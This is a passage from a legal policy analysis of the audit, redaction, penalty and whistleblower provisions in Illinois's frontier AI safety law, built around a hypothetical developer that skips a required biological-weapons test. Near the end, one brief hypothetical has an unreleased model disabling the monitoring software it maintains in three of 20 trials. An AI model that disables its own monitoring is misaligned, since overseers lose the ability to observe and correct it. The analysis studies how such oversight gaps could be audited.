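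Birch might also try to require auditors to hold clearances to see its unclassified records, and call this a security protocol. That would shut out most AI safety evaluators, who couldn't get clearances just because Birch wanted them to. The requirement might be reasonable for a few exceptionally sensitive pages if the audit team had a cleared member who could judge them, but applying it to all of Birch's test records would amount to refusing access.

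### Foreign nationals on the audit team

Export controls can restrict access to material that isn't classified. The federal Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Letting someone read a document can count as a release, even if they read it in a locked office and can't take notes. American citizens, permanent residents, and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

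Most of what a compliance auditor reads, such as meeting minutes and release dates, isn't controlled technology. Technical details about producing certain pathogens and data about military equipment are the most likely to count. A separate, stricter set of rules covers the military data.

Suppose the only biologist on Birch's audit team is a British citizen on a work visa. Whether she needs a license to read a file depends on the technology and her nationality, so a colleague from another country might need one even if she doesn't. If she needs one, Birch or the audit firm could apply for it, or an American biologist could read the controlled pages and report to the rest of the team. Both take time. Latham & Watkins advises developers to write security protocols into the auditor's contract well in advance, and the two sides could check the team's nationalities and arrange any licenses at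 the same stage.

If they don't, the biologist may be unable to see the one test she was hired to judge. Her name would still appear on the report's staff list, and readers could wrongly assume she had reviewed the test.

### When the same model does classified work

Frontier developers already do substantial national-security work. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced versions of its models for classified settings, which it said refused less often to work with classified material.

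Suppose Birch sells a model to the public and supplies an intelligence agency with a version that has weaker filters. The audit splits into several parts:

- The auditor can examine everything about the public version, including its tests, its approvals and the security of its weights.
- If Birch's engineers changed the filters on the company's ordinary computers, the auditor can probably check those records too. If cleared engineers did it on the agency's network, the auditor probably can't.
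- The agency's prompts and the model's answers are likely to be classified, and the exclusion covers many of the risks of using them.
- If the model misbehaves on the agency's network, Birch may learn of it only through a classified channel, or not at all.

Birch may also have to publish a transparency report for the agency's version, since supplying an agency probably counts as deployment. If so, it could redact the agency's name and the intended uses, but it couldn't withhold the whole report. It wouldn't have to publish one if it supplied the model mainly for the agency to evaluate, because the Act doesn't count that as deployment.

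An agency that trained its own frontier model would owe no framework or audit, because the Act applies only to nongovernmental developers.

The audit of the public version is still useful. But if Birch's framework contains 60 commitments and the auditor can't check the ten that concern classified work, an unqualified statement that Birch "substantially complied" would mislead readers. The auditor should limit its conclusion to the other 50 and state that it couldn't check ten, which it can normally do without revealing anything classified.

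### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In late 2026, AI developers found weaknesses in **cryptography**, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. These findings are a good test of the Illinois rules, though the Act wasn't yet in force.

Developers had published some earlier findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

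The later findings did concern cryptography in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They also said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

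Federal officials had given just as few details. On December 2, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) stated that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". An NSA advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), was more alarming and called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. He told people to assume that the problem involved RSA and elliptic curves, two of the most common cryptographic methods.

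It is less certain what the NSA asked the companies to do. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that both companies and Google had paused (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*), but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether all of them had. The companies' joint statement didn't mention a pause, and on December 8 the NSA pushed back on the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The NSA probably did make a request, since several news organizations reported one, but its exact terms are unknown.

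If the same events happened in 2028, with the audit duty in force, a request from the NSA would help a developer argue that a redaction was necessary for national security. But a request isn't a law, so it wouldn't entitle the developer to withhold records from the auditor. That would change if federal officials had classified the findings, and it isn't clear from the public statements whether they have. Classification wouldn't normally cover the companies' own research, but it could cover work that a small team did for the NSA.

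| | If the findings are unclassified | If they are classified |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Can read whatever the audit requires, under strict protocols | Can check unclassified dates, approvals and access lists, but needs a clearance and federal permission for the rest |
| State officials | A summary, if the developer assessed the findings as a catastrophic risk from internal use | An unclassified summary at most, unless federal officials share more |
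| Public | Redacted documents, with some explanation of each redaction | Redacted documents, probably with a vaguer explanation |

The auditor would first have to decide whether the findings were relevant to the audit. If foreign spies stole the mathematics and used it themselves to rob banks, the attack wouldn't involve a frontier model, so the risk wouldn't be catastrophic as the Act defines it. If a model could find such a weakness and exploit it without supervision, the risk could meet that definition. A developer that promised to test for unsupervised cyberattacks would then have to show that it ran the tests and acted on the results.

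The auditor could do much of this without understanding the mathematics, for example by checking the access logs to see whether the companies had restricted access as they announced. Timelines are harder to audit, because a compliance audit depends on dates and the companies consider the exact ones sensitive. The auditor could see the dates but publish only the intervals between them, for example that the safety board received the results 16 days before staff began using the model widely.

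State officials might learn very little about the discovery. As the companies described it, it wasn't a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and no model escaped control or deceived its developer. The developer would owe the Agency a summary only if it had assessed a catastrophic risk from internal use. It couldn't redact that summary under Section 10(g), which covers only published documents, but it could keep the summary general, and Illinois officials might well learn less from it than Cloudflare did from its briefing.

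The public would probably learn less from the Illinois documents than it did from the announcements in December. The developer would not have to publish a transparency report until it released the model, and the audit report could appear a year or more after the discovery.

### How broad should the protection be?

The best argument for broad protection is that nobody can take back a published secret. Organizations need time to replace weak cryptography, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem early, expect to finish replacing it in their own systems only in the first half of 2027. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Small details can also help an attacker, since a mathematician who learned which method was weak would know where to look, even without the proof.

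A developer may also have to decide quickly what to redact. If a federal official had to approve every redaction in a transparency report before publication, the developer might have to delay the model's release or publish dangerous information.

Secrecy can also harm security. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of details about the research fed speculation that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warns that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. His argument is about limits on research, not redaction, and the responsible disclosure he supports normally allows some secrecy while people fix the problem. That practice justifies temporary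 redactions much better than permanent ones.

The argument against letting developers judge their own secrecy claims is that they will be tempted to hide their mistakes. Governments can face the same temptation. After a military plane crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over the accident report because the plane had carried secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described serious maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. A federal appeals court decided in 2005 that the government hadn't committed fraud, so the officials may have been overcautious rather than dishonest. Either way, an outsider who read the report in 1953 could have separated the maintenance failures from the secrets.

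Illinois has several ways to add such an outsider:

- **Federal confirmation.** The developer could redact at once, then ask a federal agency to confirm the danger within 60 days. Illinois can't force an agency to answer, so the law would need a rule for silence. The agency may also have its own interests. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it might prefer to keep a weakness secret for longer than the public would like.
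- **A cleared reviewer.** Large accounting firms already employ people with clearances because they audit parts of the Defense Department. One of them could read the classified records and give the lead auditor an unclassified conclusion. Federal officials would still have to agree, and few people have both a clearance and expertise in AI safety.
- **A judge.** In federal public-records cases, judges can examine classified documents in private. Illinois could let the attorney general ask a judge to do the same for a developer's unclassified redactions. This is slow, but the threat of it might discourage bad claims.

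Hattingh proposes that the attorney general review trade-secret redactions. This would be harder to do for national-security redactions because the attorney general's staff may lack the clearances and expertise to judge the danger of disclosure. They could still reject obvious abuses, such as the redacted staff survey.

A simpler option than any of these would be for Illinois to make each national-security redaction lapse after a year unless the developer renewed it and explained why the danger remained. A developer could keep renewing the redaction of a weakness in common cryptography until most systems had moved to the new standards, but it would struggle to justify continuing to withhold the date of a missed safety test.

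## What state officials and the public receive

The auditor gives its report to the developer and doesn't have to send anything to the state. The developer redacts the report before state officials receive a copy.

### From the auditor to the website

Under section 10(d)(4) of the Illinois Act, the developer has 30 days from receiving the report to do three things:

1. publish a high-level summary of the findings on its website;
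2. publish the report there, with "appropriate redactions";
3. send the redacted report to the Agency and the attorney general.

The Illinois General Assembly's draft of May 11, 2026 did not include the deadline or the summary, so some later changes helped the public.

The developer writes the summary, which is probably all most people will read. Suppose the auditor concludes that Birch substantially complied, with one material deviation. Birch could probably lawfully title its summary "Independent audit confirms our compliance" and mention the deviation near the end. Omitting the deviation would be much riskier, because the summary must cover the findings and the Act bans misleading statements about compliance. The auditor can guard against an overly favorable summary by opening the report with its own one-page summary, which Birch must publish as part of the report.

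The Act has no rule about drafts. Auditors normally show a client a draft to catch factual mistakes, and the 30 days start only when the developer receives "the audit report". Birch could therefore spend three months arguing over a draft without missing a deadline. The contract could give Birch two weeks to comment and require the auditor to keep every version, so a court could later see what changed.

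### Can officials see more than the public?

The developer must also give the Agency and the attorney general access to the report on request, "with redactions" that section 10(g) permits. Officials already have a redacted copy, so it is unclear what a request would add. In section 15(f), the Illinois General Assembly exempted from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that officials hold, along with the auditor's working papers, although section 10(d) does not entitle officials to either.

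The bill's history makes this odder. Under the May 11 draft, officials could have seen the report with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law", so they would have seen most trade secrets. That draft had no specific exemption for audit reports. The Illinois General Assembly's May 19 amendment both reduced officials' access and added the exemptions, so the exemptions can't be left over from the earlier draft. Capitol News Illinois reports that the later amendments addressed several concerns, including the protection of proprietary information, which probably explains the narrower access.

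The exemptions most likely exist to cover documents that officials obtain in some other way, such as through a lawsuit, a whistleblower or a developer that volunteers them. The wording on working papers supports this reading, since it covers those papers "to the extent such materials come into the possession" of officials.

The exemption is weak evidence that the agency has a right to the unredacted report. An exemption lets an agency keep a document from the public, but it doesn't let the agency demand the document from a company. Legislators had also just removed a very similar right.

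A better argument for officials is that whether a redaction is "necessary" depends on who will read the document. Birch would lose its trade secret by publishing its training method, but normally not by showing the method to two officials who keep it confidential, so it doesn't need to redact the method from their copy. This reading would give the access clause a practical effect and explain why legislators wanted the exemptions.

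However, section 10(g) concerns documents that the developer publishes, and the Act has no special rules for storing a fuller audit report. It does have such rules for the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which officials must restrict to staff with "a specific need to know". If legislators had expected audit reports to contain trade secrets every year, they would probably have protected those reports in the same way.

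The attorney general could still ask Birch for a fuller copy. But if Birch refused, the penalty clause might not apply, because it covers a failure to "publish or transmit" a required document, and granting access on request is arguably neither publishing nor transmitting.

The yearly disclosure statement gives the Agency one other possible, but weak, basis for demanding an unredacted audit report. A developer's statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", but the contents listed in the Act are names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a court would probably limit the phrase to information of that kind.

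### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The Illinois Act doesn't authorize the Agency or the attorney general to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or give testimony. A court could treat the omission as deliberate, because legislators have granted this power elsewhere. In one of the state's higher-education laws, for example, the Illinois General Assembly let the attorney general issue subpoenas over "possible violations of this Act".

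The attorney general's best alternative is the Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act. Section 3 lets the attorney general demand sworn statements, question people under oath and examine records. Section 4 (FindLaw, *Illinois Statutes Chapter 815. Business Transactions § 505/4*) allows subpoenas "to any person", which would include the audit firm.

But the investigation must concern a practice the consumer law forbids. A violation of the Illinois Act isn't automatically consumer fraud, so the attorney general would need to suspect deception in Birch's business. Birch's December announcement that all its models had gone through biological-weapons testing would probably be enough, because customers may have relied on it. Without that announcement, the attorney general could argue that the published framework was a promise to customers. That argument is plausible but untested.

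Illinois courts don't demand much before they enforce a subpoena. The Appellate Court of Illinois' *People v. DiCosola* (2015) concerned a man who sold DVDs and seminars about foreclosure and ignored a subpoena from the attorney general. The court held that the attorney general didn't need probable cause. It considered four things:

- whether the law authorizing the subpoena was constitutional;
- whether the investigation fell within that law;
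- whether the demand was reasonable;
- whether the information was relevant.

The court also upheld an order barring him from selling his DVDs, seminars and consultations until he complied. Attorney General Kwame Raoul sought a similar ban in 2023 against Energy Acquisitions Group, which marketed electricity supply, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Illinois AG Proves Its Risky Business to Defy an Investigative Subpoena* (2023).

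A judge would hesitate to cut Illinois off from a leading AI model over a document dispute. But even a small chance of losing the state's customers could worry a developer more than a $1 million penalty. Birch's strongest defense would be that the attorney general was really enforcing the Illinois Act, so the investigation fell outside the consumer law.

The attorney general could also sue Birch under the Illinois Act and then demand the unredacted report in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Trade secrets aren't generally exempt from discovery, though judges often limit who may read them. But a lawyer needs some factual basis to file the suit, and the redactions may be hiding it.

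California has recently used both methods against OpenAI. In late September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena as part of an investigation that included the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of making deceptive safety claims. These are allegations, but the case shows that a state can investigate a frontier developer without an audit law. It may be harder to investigate a skipped test,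 which may leave no trace outside the company, than an incident that is already public.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty under section 25 of the Illinois Act if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a "compliant document" that the Act requires;
- makes a banned false or misleading statement;
- fails to have the required audit performed;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
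- breaks its own framework.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for them. The Agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but section 25 sets no penalty if they don't.

It isn't clear how a court would count the violations. Birch broke its framework by missing the August test, and its December announcement was false. If Birch treated the update as too minor for a transparency report, that report is missing too. If the second and third violations count as later ones, the maximum penalty is $7 million. If a violation counts as a later one only when it follows an earlier penalty, the maximum is probably $3 million. Even $7 million is only 0.07 percent of revenue for a developer that brings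 in $10 billion.

New York's maximum penalties are the same, but the bill its legislature first passed would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports.

Publishing the finding could cost Birch more than the penalty. Customers might leave. Private parties can't sue Birch for violating the Illinois Act, but a person harmed by its model could sue under ordinary injury law and use the published report to look for evidence. So a developer can have a strong reason to redact a finding even when the penalty is small.

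The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. Suppose Birch's auditor copies last year's conclusions and never opens a deployment log. The attorney general could argue that Birch failed to have the required audit performed, because the work didn't follow auditing standards, but the auditor would owe the state nothing. Birch could sue the auditor for breach of contract, though it has little reason to do so if the careless report is favorable. A licensed accountant might lose their license, and from 2029 California could remove a registered auditor if the state's rules apply. An AI safety firm without accountants might face only damage to its reputation.

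Illinois could fix this with a modest penalty for auditors who knowingly or recklessly sign a false report. Punishing every honest mistake would be unwise while there are so few auditors and standards, because it would deter auditors the state needs.

### When too much redaction breaks the law

A developer that redacts too much has probably failed to publish a "compliant document", because section 10(g) allows only necessary redactions. If any document with the right title were enough, the word "compliant" would add very little. Even if "appropriate" sets a looser standard for the audit report, some redactions would clearly violate it.

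Three examples show how hard a violation would be to prove:

- Birch blacks out a paragraph and gives no description or justification. Anyone can see this from the website. The attorney general could sue without knowing what the paragraph contains, and Birch would have to show that even a short label would have revealed something dangerous.
- Birch publishes a 90-page report with 85 pages blacked out, each labeled "trade secret". The amount is suspicious, since an audit report must include such things as a staff list and procedures for conflicts of interest, which are hardly ever secret. The attorney general would have a good case for a suit and could then obtain the original in discovery.
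- Birch redacts two sentences out of 90 pages and gives a plausible reason. If those sentences contain the most serious finding, this is the worst violation of the three, but from outside it looks like the most careful redaction.

Section 25 provides only for a penalty. The Act does not expressly authorize the attorney general to seek a court order to publish the hidden text, so Birch could in theory pay $1 million and keep the sentences hidden. If it did the same the next year, it would risk a penalty of up to $3 million.

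### The skipped test, from the auditor to the reader

Suppose Birch released its August update in 2028, and the auditor discovered the following January that nobody had tested it. Birch then ran the biology test, and the update scored 64, above the threshold of 60 at which Birch must switch on its special filters. The filters had been off for five months. The auditor delivered its report on March 1, 2029, with these two sentences:

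"Birch released its August update without the biological-weapons test that its framework requires. The update later scored 64 on that test, above the threshold for special filters, which had been off since August."

A careful developer might redact only the number 64. Officials and the public would then know everything important by March 31.

But suppose Birch redacts both sentences, labels them "trade secrets and public safety", and writes in its summary, "The auditor identified one deviation in our release procedures, which we have corrected."

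| | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Birch skipped the test, the update later exceeded the threshold, and the product team blamed a calculation done by hand | Whether anyone misused the update, and whatever Birch's staff kept back |
| Birch | All of this, and what its staff discussed before the auditor arrived | Possibly whether anyone misused the update |
| State officials | One deviation in release procedures, and two hidden sentences | That the deviation was a skipped biology test, and that the filters were off |
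| Reader of the website | The same as the officials | The same as the officials |

Other reports to the state might not reveal the skipped test. It isn't a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer. Birch would have to send the Agency a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using the update internally, but it hadn't assessed the update before the release.

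A persistent official might still find out what happened. A deviation from release procedures doesn't seem like a trade secret, and the auditor's assessment of internal controls may remain visible. If the auditor noted there that Birch's software doesn't block releases without a test record, the official could guess what happened and ask Birch directly. Birch could decline to answer, but the ban on misleading statements would limit what it could safely say.

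Outsiders can notice missing documents much more easily than missing tests. In September 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could check this by comparing OpenAI's public commitment with its website. The same method would not have revealed Birch's missing test, because Birch had told the public that the test took place.

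### Whistleblowers

An employee or auditor who has read the two hidden sentences could tell the attorney general what they contain. The attorney general would have reason to suspect that the December announcement was false, and so a much better basis for a subpoena or lawsuit.

Section 20 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that information shows a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the Agency, the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The developer can't use a contract to stop them. Unnecessary redaction violates the Act, so they can report that too.

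Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. Birch's directors might learn about the skipped test from a safety engineer's report before the auditor found it.

The product engineer who miscalculated the size of the August update probably isn't in a protected safety role. But legislators also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which now forbids an employer to retaliate against "an employee" for disclosing, in good faith, a violation of the Illinois Act. That covers the engineer and, on its plain wording, a junior employee of the audit firm too, because the employer doesn't have to be the company that broke the law. It is less certain that either law protects someone who works entirely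 in San Francisco, though California's own protections may apply.

If Birch fired the engineer for reporting the skipped test, the attorney general would have another way to get the documents. Under section 31 of the Illinois Whistleblower Act, the attorney general can issue subpoenas and demand sworn statements when investigating retaliation. Birch's records about the test would be relevant to whether the engineer made the report in good faith.

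Whistleblowers might also fear a lawsuit over trade secrets. Federal law gives them an immunity, which is in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. An individual isn't liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret if both of these conditions hold:

1. The person discloses it in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
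2. The person does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity covers any "individual", so it should protect the lead auditor as well as Birch's staff. The lead auditor could show the attorney general the unredacted finding to report that Birch had unlawfully hidden it. The audit firm has a weaker claim to immunity, because a company isn't an individual in the ordinary sense.

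The immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law, so Birch might still sue over the confidentiality terms in the auditor's contract. A court could well refuse to enforce a contract that stopped someone from reporting a crime or a safety violation, but the auditor would be wise to get an express exception before signing. The immunity also does not excuse breaking into files that the person had no right to open. An engineer who reads the audit report as part of her job is safe, but she may not be if she steals a colleague's password to find it.

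Courts have little experience with this immunity. Congress created it in 2016, and Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* reports what it describes as the first grant, by a federal court in Pennsylvania in 2018. The court found that the immunity covered a dismissed manager who had shared her former employer's material with her lawyer. Immunity would be harder to win against a frontier developer that claimed its most valuable secrets had been taken outside the company.

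The public-records exemption for whistleblower reports appears to cite the wrong section. It covers reports by covered employees under "Section 30", which is about duties under other laws, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct this, and the state's general exemptions might protect a confidential source anyway. Legislators should still fix it, because an employee who reads the text before calling the hotline may doubt that the report would be kept confidential.

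### What California and New York officials receive

California and New York officials receive no audit report, but they receive most of the other information that Illinois officials do.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Agency; incident and audit reports also go to the attorney general |
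| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Audit report | None | None | Redacted copy every year |
| Reports that officials may share with other parts of government | Incident and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
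| First yearly state report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The summaries of risk from internal use may be the only information a state receives about a model that the company never releases. Suppose Birch lets an unreleased model maintain the software that monitors the model's behavior. If Birch assesses whether the model could disable the monitoring, all three states should receive a summary, but the public won't, because all three exempt these assessments from public-records requests.

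The redaction clauses don't cover these summaries, so officials could see information in them that the developer had redacted from a public document. But a summary can be short and vague. A sentence such as "We assessed the model's effect on our monitoring systems and judged the risk to be low" might be enough to comply.

In California and New York, no outside auditor routinely compares that sentence with the full assessment. In Illinois, the auditor can, because the duty to send summaries is in section 10. If Birch's engineers had written in the full assessment that the model disabled the monitoring in three of 20 trials, the auditor could report that the summary was misleading. That is an advantage of the audit even if Birch later redacts the details from the report.

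SB 53 and the Illinois Act protect whistleblowers in similar ways. Both require developers to offer anonymous internal reporting with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an improvement on California. SB 53 is stronger in some respects. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, and once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so employees there must rely on the state's general law and the federal immunity.

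California will also need to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, according to the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others. That is good advice for all three states. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, so an official could read it without learning why the incident happened.

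New York officials could see more of developers' frameworks than Illinois officials do. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the new office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, as well as further information after an incident. The office could argue that this power must cover unredacted frameworks, because developers already publish their frameworks and sending officials the published versions would achieve almost nothing. New York's redaction clause, like the Illinois one, applies only to documents that developers publish. A developer would reply that legislators removed an express right to the unredacted safety protocol when they rewrote the law, and a court might well agree.

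## Whether federal law could replace or block the state audit

The Illinois audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, so the federal government has all of 2027 to replace or preempt it. **Replacement** means that Illinois accepts compliance with a federal rule instead of its own Act. **Preemption** means that federal law overrides the Act, whether or not Illinois agrees.

The difference between replacement and preemption matters most to developers that a federal law doesn't cover. If a federal audit law covered only the five biggest developers, the sixth would still have to meet Illinois's audit requirement under replacement, but might face no audit requirement under preemption.

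### How a federal rule could replace the audit

Section 17 of the Illinois Act, in the text from the Illinois General Assembly, tells the Agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers may follow instead. There are four conditions for designation:

1. The federal rule's standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.
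2. The rule does not have to make developers report incidents to Illinois.
3. The rule is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act.
4. The rule requires large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

The second item is really a concession, because it lets a rule qualify even if developers report only to federal officials. The fourth is the hardest to meet. The Act doesn't define "substantially equivalent", so the Agency would have to judge cases like these:

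- A federal law requires the same audit every two years. This probably fails, because a skipped test could go unnoticed for twice as long.
- A federal law requires a yearly audit but keeps the whole report secret. This probably fails too, since Illinois requires publication in the same subsection as the audit.
- Federal inspectors do the audit themselves. They are independent of the developer and could be stricter than a firm it hired, so this could well pass, though somebody might argue that "third-party" means a private auditor.

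Once the Agency designates a federal rule, a developer can declare that it will follow that rule. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the Act "to the extent" that it meets the federal rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) takes this to cover the corresponding state requirements, which seems right, because a federal law on audits and incidents shouldn't excuse a developer from the Illinois rules on whistleblowers.

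Breaking the designated federal rule also violates the Illinois Act, so the Illinois attorney general could sue Birch for skipping a federal audit even if federal officials did nothing. California and New York have similar clauses, but Morrison Foerster notes that theirs cover only incident reporting.

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires frontier developers to undergo audits, so nothing meets the fourth condition.

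### The voluntary federal review

The closest thing to a federal check on frontier models is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal officials must develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities and decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that some in the industry had expected a longer review.

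This review would probably not qualify under section 17, because it measures a model's capabilities, mainly in cyberattacks, while the Illinois auditor checks the company's conduct. If Birch submitted its August update, officials might learn that the update was good at finding software flaws, but they would have no particular reason to discover that Birch had skipped its own biology test. As Taft describes it, the review also includes no independent audit and no system for reporting critical safety incidents.

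The review's voluntary status may matter less than it seems. Section 17 allows the Agency to designate guidance documents, which usually bind nobody, but a developer that declares it will follow one becomes accountable to Illinois for following it. A voluntary federal standard with a full yearly audit might therefore qualify, although a strict reader could object that a voluntary standard never "requires" an audit. The June order falls too far short of such a standard for the question to arise.

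### What the president can do alone

An executive order instructs federal officials and does not by itself cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws. A federal regulation can do the same, but only if Congress authorized the agency to issue it.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws (ArentFox Schiff, *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework*). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Illinois could therefore face a lawsuit or lose funds, but its Act stays in force unless a judge blocks it or legislators repeal it.

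Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the first real test, which came in Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over the state's AI Act, but Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 before any court ruled. The suits left the legal questions open, though they may have made legislators in other states more nervous.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The statement, which was still a proposal on November 29, 2026, concerns the accuracy of AI systems, so it has little obvious bearing on a law under which an auditor checks a company's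 records.

In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House also recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" but leave states some of their authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework itself changes no law. Even if Congress adopted that wording, someone would have to decide whether a yearly audit of companies with over $500 million in revenue is an undue burden.

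No one seems to have challenged the Illinois Act in court by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account mentions no lawsuit.

### What Congress might do

Congress has the clearest power to block the audit. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

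On July 23, 2026, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on that draft, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day and lists no later action as of September.

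Section 9 of the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Unlike the June draft's ban, this one has no end date.

The governor signed the Act before the bill existed, but this gives Illinois only a weak argument that its audit isn't "new". The bill would stop states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. Judges differ on how much weight such summaries deserve, so clearer wording in the bill would help.

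Under the bill, large developers would still undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also hire a federally licensed independent verification organization, whose work would go well beyond that audit.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act assessment of very large developers (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
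| Main question | Did the developer follow section 10 and its own framework? | Do its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment |
| Gaps in access | No express duty to report them | The report must describe any material limitation |
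| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| Officials' access to the full text | No clear right | On request, for the Commerce Department and the US attorney general |
| Disputed redactions | No procedure | The Commerce Department decides within 30 days and may read the original |

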